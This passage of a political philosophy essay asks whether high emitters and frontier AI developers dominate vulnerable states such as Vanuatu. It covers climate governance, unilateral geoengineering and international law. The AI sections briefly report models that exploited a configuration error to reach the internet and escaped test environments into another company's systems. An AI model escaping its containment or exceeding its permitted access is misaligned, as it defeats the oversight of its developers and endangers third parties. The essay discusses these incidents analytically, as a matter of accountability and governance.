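She argues that just as individual freedom doesn't include a freedom to injure other people, a people's sovereignty doesn't include a right to make other people's territory uninhabitable. An authority that limited American emissions would therefore not violate American self-determination. If this is right, the United States was mistaken to invoke a sovereign right over its energy policy when it opposed Vanuatu's resolution.

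Stilz argues that a high emitter shouldn't work out its own fair share alone, because peoples reasonably disagree about the temperature limit, how much history should count, and what poor countries should have to do. If a powerful state settles these questions by itself, it makes law for everyone else. For the same reason, she rejects a "climate club" in which, say, the United States, the European Union and China write good rules and impose them on the rest. She compares such a club to a benevolent dictator, even though it might solve the climate problem.

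Stilz would let the authority order tariffs against a government that refuses to cooperate without reasonable grounds, including border charges on carbon-heavy goods. The EU already has such a charge, and Chatterjee and Kung report that developing countries complained in Antalya about its effects on them. An exporter might pay the same amount under either system, but under Stilz's, its government would have helped make the rule.

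How large a part vulnerable states would have in decisions depends on the voting system. If all 198 parties to the climate convention voted and a two-thirds majority decided, passing a measure would take 132 votes and blocking one would take 67. The 39 members of AOSIS would therefore need 28 allies to block a measure. Stilz suggests requiring separate majorities, for example in the global North and the global South, among indigenous peoples, or in each region. If small islands counted as a region, they could block a measure by themselves.

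Governments have never agreed on a voting rule for the climate talks, which still run on draft rules of procedure and take decisions by consensus. In practice, replacing consensus would require consensus, so a government that benefits from its veto can block the change.

Vanuatu's own veto is much less useful, because blocking a text doesn't cut emissions. Still, the island and least developed states that defended consensus in Antalya had a reason to, since a majority that could bind the United States could also bind them, perhaps to limits on their own growth.

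Stilz's proposal leaves open who would judge which states may authorise the institution directly. Only "reasonable cooperator" states could do so, meaning those that respect basic rights, represent their people and are willing to cooperate. Substitutes such as civil society groups would speak for peoples whose governments failed this test. If the powerful states did the judging, the authority would become the club she rejects. She also sets aside whether any of this is feasible. Even the more optimistic studies she cites find that economic sanctions secure compliance only about a third of the time. She expects tariffs to work more slowly, by weakening fossil fuel companies' influence inside the countries that refuse.

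The International Court of Justice is currently the closest thing to such an authority. Smith complained that the world had no effective climate court, and the court's 2025 opinion only partly fills that gap. The opinion isn't binding, and neither the United States nor China accepts the court's jurisdiction in advance, so Vanuatu can't sue either country there without that country's consent.

So the opinion gives the islands an authoritative statement of the law, but no judge can apply it to the largest emitters. It is more useful where an emitter accepts a court's jurisdiction or its own judges are willing to rely on the opinion. Elsewhere, Smith can still say that powerful states restrain themselves or one another, although the legal standard they can ignore is now clearer.

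### Oceania acts alone

If every shared remedy needs the emitters' cooperation, a vulnerable state might look for one that doesn't. Smith imagines Oceania, a moderately wealthy island nation that rising seas will destroy before the international climate regime can prevent it. Sea walls are inadequate or too expensive. Oceania designs a particle and releases it into the upper atmosphere, where it reflects a little sunlight back into space and slows the warming enough to save the island.

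The version of solar geoengineering that scientists have considered most seriously uses sulphate particles to copy the cooling effect of volcanic eruptions. It could work within months, and Smith says a coalition of small countries could afford it. However, it does nothing about ocean acidification and would probably disrupt rainfall. If it stopped while greenhouse gas levels remained high, temperatures would rise very quickly, an effect known as termination shock.

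The philosophers Kyle Fruh and Marcus Hedahl would use the ethics of war to defend Oceania. They argue that climate change amounts to an unjust war on low-lying nations, even though nobody intends one, and that geoengineering can be justified self-defence. Hedahl called climate change "a war of the strong against the weak" in a 2022 interview on the podcast Examining Ethics.

Smith sees the appeal of the self-defence argument. If a neighbour released a river and flooded Oceania, few people would deny Oceania's right to respond with force. But self-defence requires an unjustified attack, and some of the emissions that threaten Oceania come from people escaping dire poverty. The particles can't target only the effects of wasteful emissions, the way a soldier can aim at an aggressor. Fruh and Hedahl could reply that most emissions in rich countries are far above subsistence level, and that an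 unjust attack remains unjust even if some of those contributing to it have an excuse.

Smith's other objection is stronger. The loss of rainfall would probably hurt Africa and Asia most, where most subsistence emissions come from, so Oceania would save itself by moving the danger onto innocent people. Smith says that someone attacked by a gangster may perhaps shoot back even if a bystander could get hurt, but may not trick the gangster into going after a neighbour. It's debatable whether a drought in Africa is the same danger moved elsewhere or a new one, but either way it would harm people who have done Oceania no wrong.

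If the comparison with war holds, those people also have a right to fight back. Milgrim (2026) accepts the comparison in a doctoral thesis, *Geoengineering as Defensive War*, and finds that it leads to conflicting claims of self-defence. A country whose harvests failed could say it was defending itself by shooting down Oceania's aircraft.

The writer Oliver Morton has suggested treating such an act as civil disobedience, which might shame the high emitters into cutting faster. Smith compares this with the sit-ins at segregated lunch counters in Nashville. The protesters infringed the owners' legal right to segregate, which had little moral weight, and they accepted punishment to show their respect for law in general. Oceania, by contrast, would violate other people's legitimate claims to food and water. It does not intend to accept punishment, and no international body could reliably impose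 it.

Smith therefore calls the act a revolution. By this he means collective action that violates people's legitimate claims in order to change basic political relations, when those relations are intolerable and no rightful way of changing them is open. He sets demanding conditions:

1. The revolutionaries must be sincere and public about their aim of ending domination.
2. They must include other dominated peoples in their decisions, above all those likely to suffer.
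3. They must accept some sacrifice, such as a weaker injection that leaves Oceania paying more for its sea walls.
4. They must succeed. If the relations of power don't improve enough, the act was simply wrong, however likely success had seemed.

The last condition means that people may be right to resist the revolution at the time, even if it later turns out to be justified.

Success would protect Oceania from rising seas and give the islanders bargaining power. Smith compares them to peasants who seize land and can then hold out for better wages, because the islanders would no longer have to take whatever deal the emitters offer. They would also control when the injections stop. Rich countries may be able to adapt to gradual warming, but no country can prepare adequately for termination shock, the rapid warming that would follow if the injections stopped, so the emitters would have to cut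 emissions. Smith likens this to mutually assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other.

The threat probably would not work. Stopping the cooling would hurt Oceania and the poorest countries at least as badly as the emitters, so the emitters might not believe that Oceania would do it. If a few small countries can afford the flights, so can the United States or China. Either could take over the cooling, and Oceania would lose its leverage.

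A successful threat would create another problem by giving Oceania power over countries that never harmed it. Oceania could choose the dose and the injection site and stop when it liked, while a farmer in Niger who depends on the rains would have no say. Oceania would dominate her by the tests that Smith and other republicans apply to high emitters.

Smith's demand for inclusion is meant to address this. But he would accept "formal or informal mechanisms", and he lets the revolutionaries weigh inclusion against effectiveness and operational security. He also thinks the first injections would probably have to be secret, which would be difficult if dozens of governments were consulted. If Oceania merely listens to Niger and then decides, it dominates Niger as a kind master would. If Niger has a binding vote, it may well vote against the injections.

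Governments in the regions at risk have already raised the question of who would control solar geoengineering. Ajay Sood, the Indian government's principal scientific adviser, warned that it "may end up concentrating power in rich countries" or in private hands in the global North, according to Nexus Media News. Sood wasn't thinking of small islands, but an Indian farmer who lost the monsoon would hardly care who had caused the loss.

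A worldwide referendum wouldn't protect that farmer either. Stilz points out that cooling might benefit most people while ruining agriculture in a few countries, which would have too few voters to stop it. She would instead require a qualified majority of peoples, with protection for vulnerable minorities. Oceania could avoid dominating others by submitting its plan to a body with these rules, but it is acting alone because no such body exists.

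## Does the argument apply to frontier AI risk?

In Smith's story, Oceania would put other people's harvests at risk without their consent. Some AI researchers think the companies building frontier AI already do something similar to the whole world. Vanuatu has no such company, but if a model built in California or Beijing helped someone start a pandemic, people in Vanuatu could die, even though their government had no say in how the company built, tested or released the model.

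*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) calls the United States and China "producer states" and all other countries "dependent states". "Non-producer" is a safer term because it leaves open whether these countries are at anyone's mercy.

### How likely is a catastrophe?

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, defines a catastrophic risk as one of widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order. Chin examines six such risks. AI could help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, or help them attack computer systems. People could lose control of AI, suddenly or gradually. It could also damage the environment or destabilise relations between states.

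Nobody can estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe the way an insurer estimates the chance of a cyclone, because there are no past AI catastrophes to count. Chin complains that writers mostly describe the risk of human extinction rather vaguely. Company heads, forecasters and academics do offer judgements, but they disagree. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). But Anthropic's chief executive thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small" (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

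Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is much gloomier in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so it would probably also take an international agreement. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that companies' announcements about dangerous models may partly be "Fear, Uncertainty and Doubt" from firms that need enormous sums from investors, though they don't think the models are harmless. In 2025 a state-sponsored group got an Anthropic model to do an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work in a spying campaign against about thirty organisations.

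The disagreement matters a great deal to a complaint about risk. Suppose an AI catastrophe would kill a tenth of Vanuatu's 300,000 people. If its chance over ten years is one in 100,000, the expected loss is 0.3 deaths, and fairly modest benefits could justify the risk. If the chance is one in 100, the expected loss is 300 deaths, many times the death toll of Cyclone Pam.

### From driverless cars to whole countries

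Republicans have already written about AI, mostly about smaller dangers. Besides the self-driving cars, Maheshwari and Nyholm mention Meta, Facebook's owner. They accuse it of exposing its users, who have no effective way to hold it accountable, to theft of their private data. *Digital Domination* (2025) uses online advertising and social media algorithms to argue that AI threatens the freedom of individuals and political communities. It also notes that republicans, including Quentin Skinner, want to protect states from domination by global corporations.

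The claim that the builders of frontier AI dominate foreign countries by exposing them to catastrophe goes a step further. Smith wrote about emissions, and Maheshwari and Nyholm didn't discuss AI catastrophe, so the right-hand column below extends their conditions to a new case.

| Condition | High emitters and Vanuatu | AI producers and Vanuatu |
|---|---|---|
| No solution works without them | Yes | Yes, and outsiders have even less to offer |
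| They are less vulnerable | Mostly, for now | To cyberattack, probably; to loss of control, no |
| They are richer and better armed | Yes | Yes, and AI may widen the gap |
| Vanuatu can't hold them to account | Largely, despite the court's opinion | Yes |
| Vanuatu can't avoid the risk | Yes, short of leaving home | Partly for cyberattack, hardly at all for a pandemic |
| They can impose the risk at will | Yes, within domestic limits | Yes, within domestic limits |
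| They know what they could do | Yes | Yes, if the danger is real |

### Ninety per cent of the computing power

Smith's argument begins with bargaining strength, which is more lopsided for frontier AI than for climate. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, two countries control about 90% of the computing power that companies use to develop and run frontier systems. The same two produce about 41% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. All other governments together could therefore eliminate well over half of global emissions by cutting their own to zero, but giving up frontier AI would remove only about a tenth of the computing power.

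Catching up with the countries that build frontier AI is hard because the cost is rising so quickly. Woodward and Rogoyski report that it grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year, which would multiply it by 32 to 525 over five years. Costs can't rise that fast for long, but even a few more years of such growth would exclude nearly every country that isn't already building these systems.

The objection that Smith is only describing ordinary inequality is weaker here, because AI may itself be a source of power over other countries. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes how the first state to build superintelligence might use threats or force to shut down every other AI programme, and so make its dominance permanent. This is speculative, and Amodei's figures give some reason to doubt it. He says that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart,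 and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). A lead that short might end before anyone could use it.

States can already withhold AI from other countries. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to get licences before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models. Anthropic couldn't quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski note that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning and had no remedy under their contracts. Because such models can find weaknesses in software before attackers do, a state that produces them may be better able to defend itself than the countries it cuts off.

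### What Vanuatu can do about the risk

Vanuatu could ban AI chatbots and still be hit by a pandemic that AI helped cause. It has more control over its exposure to cyberattacks, since the AI-run attacks that Woodward and Rogoyski describe exploited familiar weaknesses such as unpatched systems and default passwords, some of which a careful ministry can fix. A poor country can prepare a little for a new disease or an AI system that nobody controls, but its people can't move somewhere safer, as villagers threatened by the sea sometimes can.

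Vanuatu also has little chance to contest the risk. The International Court of Justice's 2025 opinion is about greenhouse gases, and applying its reasoning to training an AI model would take a new legal argument. The existing checks belong to other jurisdictions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the catastrophic risks defined in Californian law and the systemic risks defined in the EU's AI Act. According to a news summary published alongside EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over at least 80 incidents in which its AI agents had escaped from testing environments, and asked for a court order requiring safeguards. Vanuatu has no comparable law and no official with a realistic chance of enforcing one against a company in San Francisco.

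Non-producers are not all in the same position. The European Union is dependent by Woodward and Rogoyski's distinction, but companies want to sell there, so they have a strong reason to obey its rules. However, a dangerous model could harm Europeans before anyone offered it for sale in Europe, and OpenAI says that the assessments in its framework apply to models it has released but only in some cases to models it uses internally.

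### The kind master's six weeks

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 are a good test of whether AI developers resemble the kind master. On 20 September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after its monitors caught a research model exploiting a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI investigated, closed the gap and resumed on 1 October. EconoTimes takes this account from OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November. OpenAI also said that it had held back some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

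Anthropic's delay was different because nothing had gone wrong. Amodei announced on 30 November that the company had put off pretraining (the first and largest stage of building a model) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the delay was mainly meant to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

The June order showed that the US government could stop Anthropic from giving models to foreigners. But the government seems to have no general power to require pauses like these, since Amodei now proposes a law that would let it block both the release of a model and its training inside the company. In September it had chosen a softer approach. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord at the White House that calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight.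 Basu reports that President Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the vice president said the same day that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them.

The companies could undo what they had done. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group recommends safeguards, company leaders accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees them, so everyone involved is part of OpenAI. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, says that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue a frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).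 It treats full safety cases, the evidence-based arguments used in other dangerous industries, as a goal. Until a law requires such documents, OpenAI decides what they must contain and whether they are good enough.

Anthropic could likewise have started its training run in November, or can add another six weeks in January. Amodei writes that the company would stop altogether if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He may well mean it, but a master who sincerely promises never to use the whip still has the power to use it.

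Competition does constrain both companies, but it discourages them from waiting, since a company that waits for long may fall behind. It may also explain why their restraint is so modest. Lifland's group estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. Anthropic has also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before it uses a new model for research into more capable ones. The group estimates that dangerous capabilities would arrive two to four weeks later if Anthropic kept this up. In August, when OpenAI announced an earlier pause in some of its work, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) remarked that both companies were slowing down but neither was stopping.

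Unlike the kind master, Amodei is asking for a law that would limit his own discretion. If Congress passed it, Anthropic would have to answer to the American government, and through it to American voters. Vanuatu would probably be safer, but it couldn't enforce the law, just as the village next to Borland couldn't enforce a cap that only Borland's citizens had the power to enforce.

An international rule could do more. OpenAI says it will advocate for compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China and applauds their new hotline for reporting incidents. But if only these two producers made the rules, Smith could describe the result as he described the Paris Agreement.

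### A gun that may not be loaded

So far the AI case looks at least as strong as the climate case. But the sea around Vanuatu has already risen, while an AI catastrophe is a possibility that some experts take far more seriously than others. Maheshwari and Nyholm discuss an example that helps show why this difference matters, in which a friend plays Russian roulette on you while you sleep. The gun doesn't go off and you never find out, but he has still wronged you.

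The charge that AI developers dominate Vanuatu by exposing it to catastrophe holds only if frontier AI is really dangerous. Critics of AI alarm in effect deny that it is. If they are right, the developers are like a man who points a toy gun at you and has no power over your life, even if he believes the gun is real. They may still dominate Vanuatu in other ways. This is the biggest weakness in the comparison, because the danger from climate change is already established.

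Timing further weakens the case for extending the charge to frontier AI. Suppose that today's models can't cause a catastrophe and that only a much later system could. Then, by Pettit's distinction between present power and future risk, Vanuatu has good reason to worry about a future master but doesn't yet have one. One could reply that the companies already exist and that each new model brings them closer to that system. This reply works if what they do now raises the risk, but not if several more harmless generations lie in between, each with a chance for governments to step in.

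Amodei's optimism restores some of the charge's strength. He says that the size of the risk depends heavily on what AI's builders and governments choose to do, and rejects the comparison to rolling dice with fixed odds. If he is right, the builders' power goes beyond choosing whether to build, because every decision about testing, security or speed also helps determine how safe people in Vanuatu will be. Pettit's requirement that a dominating agent know what it can do also poses little difficulty for the charge, since Anthropic describes the danger to its own investors.

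### Companies impose the risk and states permit it

Climate damage comes from millions of private acts, but frontier AI comes from far fewer actors. Six companies signed the White House accord, and a small group of executives can approve a training run. Pettit counts corporate bodies as agents, so a company could dominate Vanuatu directly.

That doesn't excuse the state. The June order showed that the US government can intervene quickly when it wants to, so its preference for self-regulation is a decision to let the risk continue. Similarly, the International Court of Justice held that states must regulate fossil fuel companies. The division between companies and states therefore strengthens the charge by adding a second dominator, though it also lets each blame the other.

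The argument would be different if the AI systems themselves were to blame. In July 2026 several OpenAI models, running with reduced safeguards, got out of what the company believed was an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Much of the press said the models had gone rogue. Woodward and Rogoyski object that this shifts responsibility away from the people who turned off the safeguards and failed to isolate the environment. Their objection also matters for domination, because the complaint against OpenAI is about what its staff could have done differently, whereas a machine that nobody controls would be more like one of Pettit's natural hazards, or perhaps a new kind of master.

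Because frontier AI involves so few actors, the charge also avoids a problem with the climate version, where no single government controls the outcome. If the more worried experts are right, one AI company could cause a catastrophe on its own with one badly controlled model, and Vanuatu could name the company. However, no company could make Vanuatu safe by stopping. If all American companies stopped today and the Chinese ones continued at their present pace, Amodei's figures imply that the Chinese companies would match today's American models within about a year. The charge against each company still holds, because domination depends on the power to interfere.

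Companies can give this power away. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a model whose weights it planned to let anyone download. British and American government testers had it attack a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to get through. It succeeded in one attempt out of ten, compared with six or seven for the best closed models. Once people have copied the weights, neither Moonshot nor the Chinese government can get them all back. Moonshot chose to create that risk, but it then has no more control than Vanuatu over what strangers do with the model.

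### Builders who share the danger

Smith's premise that the stronger side is less vulnerable largely fails for the worst AI risks. A pandemic would also kill people in San Francisco, and an AI system that had escaped human control would have no reason to spare them. Because AI developers share the danger, they have a motive to take care that a coal company far from the rising seas lacks.

Vanuatu gains no leverage from AI producers being in danger too. In the invented climate example, the island's refusal began to matter once the emitter stood to lose something without a deal. An AI producer that feared for its own survival would want an agreement with the other producer, and Vanuatu's signature would add little to its safety. Producers who share the danger can still be guilty of domination, since domination can be mutual, as it is between the two drunk drivers. The shared danger weakens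 Smith's argument about unequal bargaining much more than Maheshwari and Nyholm's argument about risk.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who warns that a few individuals in control of superhuman AI would hold more power than anyone in history. On that view, the builders threaten to dominate Americans as well as foreigners, so it is inaccurate to describe the threat as producer states dominating non-producer states. But American voters, unlike people in Vanuatu, can at least help elect a Congress that regulates the companies.

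### No old debt, and some benefits

Frontier AI has no history comparable to two centuries of emissions or the colonial plantations that Blomfield describes. Vanuatu can't show that anyone's past AI research harmed it, so it has no comparable claim to repair. This weakens a complaint about historical injustice. It weakens the charge of domination much less, because that charge is about what AI developers can do now. Older inequality may still help explain why only some countries can afford the computing power, but that link is weaker than the one between the islands' plantations and their exposure to the sea.

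The benefits are harder to dismiss. Amodei expects AI to bring great advances in medicine and science and to reduce poverty, and Vanuatu could gain a lot from cheaper diagnosis or better storm forecasts. If the benefits are large and the risk is small, its people might reasonably want the companies to carry on, and their complaint about harm would mostly disappear. They could still object that nobody asked them, because people can benefit from another's power and still be dominated by it, as a slave is when his master pays for an excellent doctor.

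If countries can receive the benefits only with permission, the benefits make them more dependent. A hospital that had built its work around one of Anthropic's two withdrawn models would have lost access to the model in June 2026 because of a foreign government's order, and would have had nobody to appeal to.

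## Would vulnerable states gain by making the claim about AI?

Poorer governments have said far more about having to do without AI than about their people dying in a catastrophe it causes. They can now raise both concerns at the UN, where the General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance in 2025. Delegations from 163 countries attended the first dialogue in Geneva in July 2026 (CADE, *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*). António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said that 111 of those countries had never taken part in a discussion of AI before (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026).

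### What governments have said

In Geneva, Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, called AI "first and foremost" a development issue. It asked for money, training and technology, and for rules that leave governments their "policy space". At a preparatory meeting in May, the G77 had come closer to complaining about power, saying that a few countries and corporations, mainly in the North, control AI's data and computing power, and that voluntary approaches can't deal with systemic risks on their own. But it named harms such as bias, surveillance and exclusion. The words "domination", "colonialism", "self-determination" and "catastrophe" don't appear in either statement, or in the G77's statement of January 2026.

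Other bodies have similar priorities. The South Centre, an intergovernmental research organisation of developing countries, warned in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) of lasting dependence on foreign AI, including systems trained on those countries' own data. In April 2025 the African Union and many of its members backed a declaration in Kigali that proposed a $60 billion fund for AI in Africa. AOSIS doesn't seem to have taken a position on AI, which is unsurprising since it exists mainly to negotiate on climate.

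When small states do talk about danger, they mostly mean cyberattacks. At a UN forum on computer security, Pacific governments have raised concerns about threats to their undersea cables, according to Digital Watch's *1st meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism*. In *The Amplified Sovereignty Paradox*, a presentation from the Maldives, Shareef (2026) argued that small islands face the same AI risks as everyone else, but with weaker institutions and more dependence on their suppliers.

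The strongest words from a vulnerable state came from Barbados, which hosted a summit on AI safety with the UN on 23 November 2026. Prime Minister Mia Mottley said that small states often get no chance to give their view on rules that affect them. She agreed that an AI company should pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in Barbados. She also wanted her government to buy a company's models only if it got a "kill switch" to cut off access to them in an emergency.

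Making the company pay would address a complaint about harm. The switch is a modest check on power, and would give a buyer something like the control that Washington used over Anthropic's models in June. But it would work only on models that Barbados had bought, so it wouldn't stop a criminal abroad from using the same model against the bank, or slow the training of the next model.

Guterres went further than any government. At the same summit he warned of "power without responsibility", and the next day he told the Security Council that "power on this scale cannot go unaccountable", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that he also said countries exposed to the technology should have a voice in decisions about it. His complaint is very nearly the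 republican one, though he aimed it mostly at companies.

No government appears to have described the risk of a foreign-made AI catastrophe as domination, colonialism or a breach of self-determination. But two coalitions of civil society groups told the Geneva dialogue that AI had strengthened the "neocolonial structures of development" and that a handful of American and Chinese corporations dominate it, according to CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance*. They want a "South-led AI paradigm", according to Lean's *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance* (2026). So they too are mainly objecting to being excluded.

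### Shut out or endangered

A government can describe both exclusion from AI and exposure to its risks as domination, but the remedies often conflict. A country that is shut out wants AI producers to share more, while a country in danger may want them to hold back.

| Measure | Effect on exclusion | Effect on danger |
|---|---|---|
| Licences before foreigners may use the most advanced models | Worse | Better, if they keep attackers out |
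| Letting anyone download a model's weights | Better | Worse |
| Shared computing centres for poor regions | Better | Little change |
| Teams that respond to cyberattacks in poor countries | Better | Better |
| Slower development of new models | Worse, if benefits come later | Better |

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department tried to ration access to advanced chips and model weights by sorting countries into tiers, with easy terms for trusted allies and quotas for many others. Within four months it announced that it would drop the scheme. Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, argue that poorer countries experience such controls as "enforced technological underdevelopment". They also think the controls give people poor protection, because small specialised systems running on ordinary hardware can be weapons too. If so, the excluded countries lose access for very little gain in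 safety.

The June 2026 order is harder to dismiss. Anthropic had reported that a preview of its most advanced model found critical weaknesses in every major operating system and browser, and Woodward and Rogoyski say that this kind of ability reportedly prompted the order. The order may have made people in Vanuatu safer by keeping such a model from attackers, but it also denied their government a tool for finding weaknesses in its own systems before attackers did.

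Woodward and Rogoyski advise small and middle powers to hedge with models whose weights they can download, since no foreign government can easily switch off a copy that a ministry runs itself. But extortion gangs can download the same models, and Woodward and Rogoyski report that the safeguards on one of them, Kimi K3, didn't stop it from attempting attacks when testers asked.

How a government should rank the two complaints depends heavily on how likely it thinks a catastrophe is. Suppose that in a country of a million people, AI diagnosis would save 200 lives a year and an AI catastrophe would kill 100,000. Slowing development enough to delay the diagnosis by a year would mean 200 more deaths, so it would be worth accepting only if it cut the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.2 percentage points. A minister who puts that chance at one in 10,000 should oppose the delay even if it removed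 the danger entirely, while one who puts it at one in 100 should accept the delay if it removed more than a fifth of the danger.

The conflict shrinks if the country can use existing models while the producers wait. Crop advice and translation probably don't need next year's most capable system. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, made roughly this argument at the Barbados summit, saying that AI was in some ways moving faster than safety but should spread faster in the global South. His position could still be right even though it benefits Microsoft, which sells AI.

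Summit participants asked for both an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control and regional pools of the chips that run AI, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Help with emergencies would serve both aims. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said that high-income countries have 500 teams for responding to computer security incidents and low-income countries have six, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

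The G77 has a diplomatic reason to complain about exclusion rather than danger. China is one of the two producers, negotiates alongside the bloc and offers its members help. It chairs a UN group on AI training and capacity with Zambia, a least developed country, according to Fudan University's *Thematic Meeting of the Group of Friends on International Cooperation* (2026). The G77 can aim a complaint about exclusion at the North, as it mostly did in May, but a complaint about danger has to include China and could split the bloc, as limits on emissions did.

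The demand for policy space also weakens vulnerable states' case. If every government may set its own AI policy without outside interference, so may the American and Chinese governments, and Vanuatu has no standing to question what their companies train. The United States used the same reasoning about energy when it opposed Vanuatu's climate resolution.

### Coal, patents and AI

*Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* (Abungu, Malonza and Adan, 2023) argues that countries such as India, Singapore and Brazil could do more to prevent an AI catastrophe than researchers assumed. Such a country might host the supercomputers or data centres that train dangerous systems, supply the workers who rate a model's answers during training, or have developers who adapt freely released models. The paper also gives examples from climate and patents of developing countries shaping international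 rules, partly through how they described their own interests.

In the climate talks, developing countries said that moving away from fossil fuels would hold back their growth. The Kyoto Protocol then set no emissions targets for them. This was fair to most of them, but it also left China free to become the largest emitter, and island states suffer the effects.

They said that public health mattered more than drug companies' patent rights. In 2001, during the AIDS crisis, World Trade Organization members declared that patent rules should not stop governments from protecting health. They confirmed that a government may license a manufacturer to make a patented drug without the patent owner's consent. A government can use that power or threaten to use it when negotiating a price, and Brazil did both. A republican would value this power more than a promise of cheap medicine, because a government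 that has it doesn't need the company's goodwill.

Abungu and colleagues then asked what would happen if developing countries came to see highly capable AI as crucial to their development. They meant systems that outperform the best humans at advanced tasks and can plan with an understanding of their own strategic position. The question was hypothetical in 2023. The G77's recent statements come close to that view, although the group asks for AI in general rather than for such systems.

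If developing countries came to want the most powerful systems, they might resist limits on them as they once resisted limits on coal. One with cheap electricity might offer a site to a company that found the rules at home too strict. Vanuatu would then be in danger from a fellow member of the G77, which could sincerely defend its decision as a way to escape poverty.

The success over drug patents would be hard to repeat with the dangers of AI. A government can license a factory to copy a pill, and it could conceivably demand something similar for a useful AI model, but it can't use a licence to stop a training run in California. The assets that Abungu and colleagues describe are also very unevenly spread. India had built 18 supercomputers under its national programme by 2023. Vanuatu has nothing comparable to offer or withhold, though its vote in the General Assembly counts for as much as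 India's.

### Asking the court again

The General Assembly could ask the International Court of Justice what states must do to prevent catastrophic harm from AI that companies develop on their territory. As with the climate request, no AI-producing state could veto it, and small states have recent experience running such a campaign.

Nuclear weapons are a closer precedent than climate, because a few states held them and everyone else was exposed. In December 1994 the General Assembly voted 78 to 43 to ask the court whether the threat or use of nuclear weapons was ever lawful. The judges answered in July 1996 that it would generally be illegal. They couldn't decide about extreme self-defence when a state's survival was at stake, and no nuclear power disarmed in response to the opinion.

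In 2014 the Marshall Islands tried to sue all nine nuclear-armed states at the International Court of Justice. Only the cases against Britain, India and Pakistan went ahead, because the other six states didn't accept the court's jurisdiction. In 2016 the court dismissed those three cases without deciding whether anyone had broken the law. It held that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands filed, because the three governments had no way of knowing that the Marshall Islands was accusing them in particular.

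So vulnerable states have a legal reason to make an accusation early and to name the accused. Doing so still wouldn't let Vanuatu sue the United States or China, but it might matter in a case against another state that later hosted a dangerous developer.

An advisory opinion on AI could repeat the main gain of the climate case, an authoritative statement of what careful governments must do. But asking too soon is risky. The court could be strict about emissions because the science was settled. There is no such agreement yet about AI catastrophe, and the UN's scientific panel on AI has published only a preliminary report. If judges found the evidence too uncertain to require much, AI producers would cite that finding for years.

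The time a campaign takes is another disadvantage. Six years passed between the Pacific students' first campaign and the climate opinion. An AI campaign that began now and took as long would end in 2032, but Guterres wants governments to agree on a framework within a year.

### A small chance of disaster

Vulnerable states could also argue that the duty to prevent serious harm across borders already covers AI. The court has already extended that duty from smelter fumes to the climate, so it isn't limited to one technology. In 2001 the International Law Commission, the UN body that drafts and restates international law, said that the risks states must guard against include a low probability of disastrous harm. An AI catastrophe fits that description better than sea-level rise, which is close to certain.

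But the commission limited its draft articles to harm through physical consequences. That would include an engineered disease but probably not the theft of money from a bank in Barbados, though the wider customary duty might cover it. Most of what small states have complained about is non-physical harm like the theft.

Vanuatu might find it easier to show who caused an AI disaster than who caused a crop failure linked to climate change. If an agent escaped from one company's test environment and destroyed the country's land records, investigators could perhaps trace it, and the company might admit responsibility, as OpenAI did after its models broke into Hugging Face. Nobody would need to work out how much of the damage to attribute to a state that produced a tenth of global emissions. The law is least useful in the worst cases, because compensation means little after a pandemic that has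 killed millions. In those cases, the islands need the preventive part of the duty, including notice and consultation.

If that applied to AI, the United States might have to tell other governments before an unusually dangerous training run. It would surely refuse, and Vanuatu couldn't take it to court. But a government that asked for notice and was refused would at least have shown who makes the decision. A request also costs much less than a lawsuit.

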